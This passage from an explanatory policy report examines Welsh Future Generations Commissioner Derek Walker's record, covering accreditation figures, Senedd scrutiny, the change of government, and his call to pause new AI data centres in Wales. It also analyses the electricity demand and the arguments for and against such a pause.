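Walker reports a 38 per cent increase in accredited public bodies since the report, but he does not give the numbers behind it. The 2025 report says that "only 13 of 56 public bodies have done so", where "done so" could mean either gaining accreditation or committing to a plan. If 13 bodies were accredited then, a rise of five to 18 would match Walker's figure almost exactly, and about two-thirds of the 56 would still lack accreditation.

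The July briefing attaches the same 38 per cent to a different number. It says that 27 public bodies have "supported" the recommendation, "a 38% increase since publication of the report". But a rise to 27 would be 35 per cent from 20 and 42 per cent from 19, so no whole starting number gives 38 per cent. The most likely explanation is that 27 bodies support accreditation, 18 have achieved it, and the briefing conflates the two.

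The cause of the increase is also uncertain, because five employers are too few to separate Walker's influence from the First Minister's. The First Minister had written to all public bodies in December 2024 encouraging them to seek accreditation, and had sent similar letters in earlier years. After the report, Cynnal Cymru, the charity that runs accreditation in Wales with government funding, promised to follow up with public bodies and help them meet their "new obligation". They had no such obligation, since Walker can only recommend, but his report could still have contributed by giving a charity with practical expertise a reason to contact them.

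### Scrutiny in the Senedd

While public bodies prepared their replies, the Senedd's Equality and Social Justice Committee was examining whether the Act had worked. It concluded in 2026 that the law was important but needed strengthening.

The most serious criticism of the Act is that it has had too little effect. The official well-being statistics for 2025 showed that poverty and health inequalities had persisted and healthy life expectancy had fallen. Many of the national goals remained off track, as the Commissioner acknowledges in his briefing. Walker does not dispute this, and told the BBC that he was "frustrated at progress". In his report he points to austerity, Covid-19 and conflict abroad, which public bodies could not control, and credits the Act with helping to bring about ambitious transport policies and a new school curriculum. Outside forces may also explain some of the successes,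 such as the 27 per cent fall in direct carbon emissions since 2015 that he lists as a sign of progress.

The committee was kinder about cost, saying that Walker and his team offered "good value for money", a comment he passed on to the new ministers. His office costs little by government standards. The greater burden is probably the time that 55 public bodies spend on objectives, annual reports and partnership meetings. Walker proposes to reduce that burden by simplifying the partnerships. He found that the Welsh Government had created them "seemingly on an ad hoc basis", and that many Public Services Boards lacked the resources to work properly.

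The third criticism is that nobody can enforce the Act's aims. In reply, Walker gave the committee a list of priorities for reform. He wants a full review of the law, including a national conversation about the Wales people want, in time for the United Nations to update its Sustainable Development Goals in 2030.

Some of the Act's supporters have more practical concerns. More than 200 people answered a survey by the Commissioner's office in autumn 2025. The resulting *Stakeholder Survey Report* (2025) concludes that the Act needs more practical support, sustainable funding and a "renewed focus on outcomes". New legal powers would not provide the support or the funding.

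### A new government

Plaid Cymru replaced Labour in government after the May 2026 election. By September, Buckland-Jones (2026) had asked on behalf of the conservation charity WWF Cymru whether the new government was doing enough, in *What has Plaid Cymru achieved for the environment*.

Plaid Cymru had promised in its manifesto to review the WFG Act and work with Walker to make sure it delivers "meaningful, measurable change". In doing so, the party took up the first of his 50 recommendations, which Labour had left for later. It also promised a simpler system of regional partnerships and a more active role for the public in government decisions, both close to what he had asked for.

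A review of "measurable" change could be difficult for Walker, because it will have to assess what the Act and its Commissioner have achieved, and his own figures are mostly counts of promises. He would be wise to publish the numbers of bodies behind his percentages before ministers ask for them.

In July Walker said he would request an updated response to his recommendations by 1 November 2026. That date is close to the new government's deadline for publishing its well-being objectives. The objectives matter more because ministers must take all reasonable steps to meet them, whereas they can accept a recommendation in principle without acting on it.

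## What has Walker said about artificial intelligence and digital technology?

Derek Walker has talked about AI since he launched Cymru Can in 2023, but for most of that time he said much less about it than about food. He made his most forceful statement on AI on 20 November 2026, when he called for a pause on new AI data centres in Wales.

### A theme in the 2023 strategy

Walker hoped that new technology would improve healthcare, transport and education, according to Khub's *Future Generations Commissioner for Wales* (2024), which summarises the strategy's passage on AI and digital technology. He also wanted organisations to adopt AI in a way that supported human rights, social well-being and fairness.

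Walker saw obstacles in Wales's skills gap, lack of infrastructure and, in some areas, lack of data. Almost one in five people lacked basic digital skills. A health board that moved its appointments to an AI system could therefore save money but make it harder for many patients to see a doctor. The Act's goal of a more equal Wales should prompt the board to think about those patients before signing the contract.

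### One finding among 37

In his 2025 report, Walker concluded that the Welsh public sector was "not adequately prepared" for the benefits and risks of AI. He placed this finding, one of 37, under the well-being economy mission, but it would have fitted just as well under implementation because it applies to hospitals and schools as much as to economic policy. He did not give AI its own chapter, as he did food, or include it in the report's overall conclusions or 11 calls to action.

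Walker's other publications show similar priorities. His 2024–25 annual report has a chapter on food but none on AI. In *Wales must think 100 years ahead not 100 days*, from the start of the new Senedd term in 2026, he urged politicians to protect people from future crises in food, energy, nature and public health.

The annual report that the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales published in July 2026 includes a three-page chapter called "AI & the Future", compared with five pages on food. Walker does not mention AI in *A year of impact powering change*, his summary of the report.

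### The Welsh Government's AI policy

The Welsh Government launched its AI Plan for Wales in November 2025. Gregory (2025) reported in *New plan to embed benefits of AI across Wales* that this was a week after the launch of the AI Growth Zone in north Wales. The UK Government designates these zones for building AI data centres and related infrastructure, and south Wales also has one.

The plan aims to attract investment and raise productivity, teach people of all ages to use AI, spread the benefits fairly, and ensure that public services use AI safely and transparently. Ministers also agreed that AI in Wales should be "Ethical, Empathetic, Enterprising and Effective".

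The Welsh Government claims in its AI plan that the WFG Act makes its approach to AI unique. Its *AI plan for Wales integrated impact assessment* explains that every decision on developing or adopting AI must take account of more than the immediate benefits. This is the Act's ordinary duty to consider the long term, applied to AI.

Some of the government's other measures are more practical:

- The Welsh Government publishes records of the algorithms and AI tools it uses, following a UK standard on transparency.
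- The Workforce Partnership Council, which brings together the government, public employers and trade unions, has produced guidance on AI at work. Welsh Government's *Wales’ public sector leading the way in responsible AI use* describes its two reports, one on technology that manages people and the other on how well public sector workers understand AI.
- A Strategic AI Advisory Group, newly established in January 2026, advises ministers on responsible use and on AI's environmental effects.

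These measures address part of Walker's criticism. The report on workers' understanding is the most relevant, because employers can use it as a baseline for judging their training. But guidance alone will not prepare 55 public bodies, which still have to find money for training and people who know how to buy AI systems.

Walker can only advise them, whereas the Welsh Language Commissioner's AI policy rests on enforceable standards.

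### The call for a pause

Walker wants approvals of new AI data centres to stop until Wales has national guidance and safeguards, and he wants decisions about the centres to follow the WFG Act, according to Price (2026), in *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres*.

Accounts differ on which data centres Walker wants to pause. The English headline of Walker's own release refers to "all AI data centres", which might seem to include those already running, but the Welsh headline, *Comisiynydd Cenedlaethau’r Dyfodol yn galw am atal pob datblygiad canolfan ddata* (2026), makes clear that he means new developments. Shipton (2026) reported in *Countryside charity joins call for moratorium on new data centres in Wales* that Walker wanted to pause approvals for all new data centres, whether or not they were for AI. The narrower version, covering only AI data centres,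 is probably right, since Walker's office used it in both languages.

A data centre can both run AI models and store a hospital's records, and its owner can change the equipment later. If ministers paused only AI data centres, a developer could apply to build a general one and install AI chips after it opened. Ministers would need a test that planning officers could use, perhaps based on the amount of power or the type of cooling. Pausing every data centre would be simpler, but it would also delay ordinary ones that businesses and public services need.

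Walker's call for a pause on data centres is also a change of emphasis from 2023, when he listed a lack of infrastructure among the obstacles to AI in Wales. The two positions are compatible if "infrastructure" meant things like broadband, or if he wants data centres to go ahead once there are rules for them, which would fit his asking for a pause rather than a ban.

Councils usually decide planning applications one at a time, but all data centres draw on the same electricity grid, water supply and national carbon budget. The Act provides a reasonable basis for considering their combined demands, because its five ways of working include long-term thinking and integration. However, the seven goals do not determine whether Wales should build data centres. A prosperous Wales is supposed to be both innovative and low-carbon, and a large data centre could support innovation while making it harder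 to keep emissions low.

### Who could impose it

Walker addressed his call to the Welsh Government, which is well placed to act on it. Its ministers write national planning policy and can "call in" an application, which means they decide it instead of the council.

Ministers had just done this in Cardiff. Shipton (2026) reported in *Huge data centre planned for Cardiff 'called in' by Welsh Government* on 12 November that they had called in a large data centre in the east of the city, less than 24 hours before the council's planning committee was due to meet. Campaigners had feared that councillors would follow their officers' recommendation and celebrated the decision as a victory. The victory may be temporary, because ministers can still approve the project.

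Councils would find it harder to impose a pause themselves, because a developer can appeal if a council takes too long to decide. The Act does not apply to developers or to the UK Government, which chooses the AI Growth Zones.

Walker has identified a gap in Welsh planning policy. According to Senedd Research's *Data centres in Wales* (2026), the policy does not explicitly mention data centres, although the English and Scottish frameworks do. Welsh councils therefore do not have to give specific weight to the need for them. If new guidance recognised this need, it would strengthen developers' cases and might disappoint some of the people asking for it.

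### How much electricity is at stake

Wales had 154 megawatts (MW) of data centre capacity in 2024, the most in Great Britain outside London. Senedd Research lists five proposed developments that are far larger than this suggests:

| Place | Proposed capacity |
|---|---|
| Bridgend | About 600 MW |
| Anglesey | 349 MW |
| Newport | 200 MW |
| Cardiff | 150 MW |
| Cardiff | 148 MW |

Together they come to about 1,450 MW, more than nine times the 2024 total. Even the smallest exceeds the 20 to 100 MW that is normal for a very large, or "hyperscale", data centre.

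The UK Government believes that the South Wales zone could use more than 1 gigawatt (GW) by the early 2030s. Senedd Research calculates that 1 GW is 13 per cent of the 7.9 GW of electricity capacity that Wales had in 2024.

That figure gives a sense of scale, but it compares demand with capacity, which is what Wales's power stations, wind farms and solar panels could produce if they all ran at full output at once. They never do, and data centres run day and night, so data centres would use a larger share of the electricity Wales actually generates. If Welsh generators averaged a third of their capacity over the year, for example, a constant demand of 1 GW would take about 38 per cent of their output.

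However, the comparison does not show that Wales would run short of electricity. It compares data centres hoped for in the 2030s with the generators Wales had in 2024, and developers may build less than they propose. Wales also shares a grid with England and Scotland, so its data centres need not rely on Welsh power. Demand will rise even without them. In April 2025 the then Cabinet Secretary for Economy, Energy and Planning told the Senedd (2025) that Welsh electricity demand would increase by 300 per cent by 2050.

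Getting a grid connection may be the more immediate problem. In May 2026 Britain's grid operator had around 173 requests to connect new data centres, totalling more than 100 GW, and the energy regulator Ofgem thinks there are too many in the queue. Some Welsh projects would probably have to wait whatever ministers decided, so a short pause would be less damaging than it sounds, but also less urgent. Walker's review of energy policy, Project Ynni, would be a sensible place to examine how data centres affect other users' connections.

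### Supporters of a pause

Friends of the Earth, the environmental campaign group, asked for a pause before Walker did. Its petition, *Demand a pause on data centres in Wales*, was already online in October. In it, the group objects to the electricity and water that data centres use and argues that they worsen extreme heat and air pollution. It also accuses some Welsh councils of approving applications without fully considering the effects on people, wildlife and the climate.

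CPRW, the Welsh countryside charity, backed Walker's call in early December. It wants approvals to stop until the combined environmental impact of all the new data centres has been fully assessed.

Walker, CPRW and Friends of the Earth all want a pause but would end it at different points. Walker wants guidance and safeguards first, which ministers could in theory write in a few months. The assessment CPRW wants could take longer. Friends of the Earth wants a plan that explains why Wales needs data centres and how many it can support while meeting its climate and nature targets, which comes close to asking for a limit on the number. If ministers published modest guidance next year, it might satisfy Walker but would not satisfy the other two.

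Water use is one of the harder effects to predict. AI chips run hotter than other computer equipment, so operators tend to cool them with liquid, which absorbs heat better than air. Senedd Research expects liquid cooling to increase as AI projects grow. How much water this takes depends on the design, because some systems recirculate the same liquid. In answer to a Senedd question on the subject, *WQ98006* (2026), the previous Welsh Government said that officials were discussing cooling technologies with operators. National guidance could build on those discussions by setting a standard that every applicant had to meet.

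### The case against a pause

Prime Minister Andy Burnham has refused a UK moratorium on data centres. James (2026) reported in September, in *Burnham rejects call from Labour MP for moratorium on data centres*, that Burnham understood people's concerns but thought data centres could be a "magnet" for investment. A week before Walker's call, Chancellor John Healey was ready to back more data centres to hold sensitive information but wanted to avoid the "free-for-all" that has caused a backlash in the United States, according to Corbett (2026) in *Healey keen for more UK data centres*.

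The UK Government expects the South Wales zone to bring £10 billion of investment and at least 5,000 jobs, with around 3,400 more jobs in the north. It has also set aside £5 million for each zone to help local businesses adopt AI and to develop skills.

The investment estimates are more convincing than the job estimates. The job totals include temporary work, presumably much of it in construction, and a finished data centre needs few staff because it is highly automated. Action to Protect Rural Scotland, a countryside charity, has questioned the UK Government's estimates, and evidence from the United States suggests that data centres create local jobs but fewer than their advocates claim. Even if the official figures are right, £10 billion of investment would create 5,000 jobs, or one for every £2 million.

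A better objection is that a pause in Wales would do little to reduce the demand for computing. A developer could build in England instead, using the same grid and causing much the same emissions, while Wales lost the investment. But a pause could still prevent local harm from noise, land use and pressure on water supplies.

The location of data centres within Wales also matters. Industry experts suggest placing them in areas with plenty of wind, hydro, nuclear or other low-carbon power, and many existing sites reuse former industrial land. Ministers can encourage this much more easily through national policy than by calling in applications one at a time.

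The Plaid Cymru government has reasons to hesitate. Adam Price, a cabinet member, considers it crucial that Wales benefits from hosting data centres, which suggests he wants better terms for them rather than an end to building. Wilkinson-Dix (2026), in *Data Centres, SMRs and the challenge for Plaid*, was already asking in September how ministers should respond to an "increasingly contested" industry. Calling in the Cardiff application gave ministers more time on one project. A pause would commit them to writing the guidance Walker wants, and businesses would soon ask for a date.

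### The safety of advanced AI

Walker's main statements on AI concern its use in public services and the effects of data centres. The 2023 passage, the 2025 finding and the call for a pause are not about whether developers can keep very capable AI systems under control, a question that matters a great deal to future generations. The "risks" in the 2025 finding could include loss of control, but the finding is about how well prepared Welsh public bodies are.

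The Act's scope may partly explain this emphasis, because it covers organisations that buy AI systems but not the companies that build the most advanced ones, which are mostly outside Wales. Walker could still take up the question under his advisory powers.
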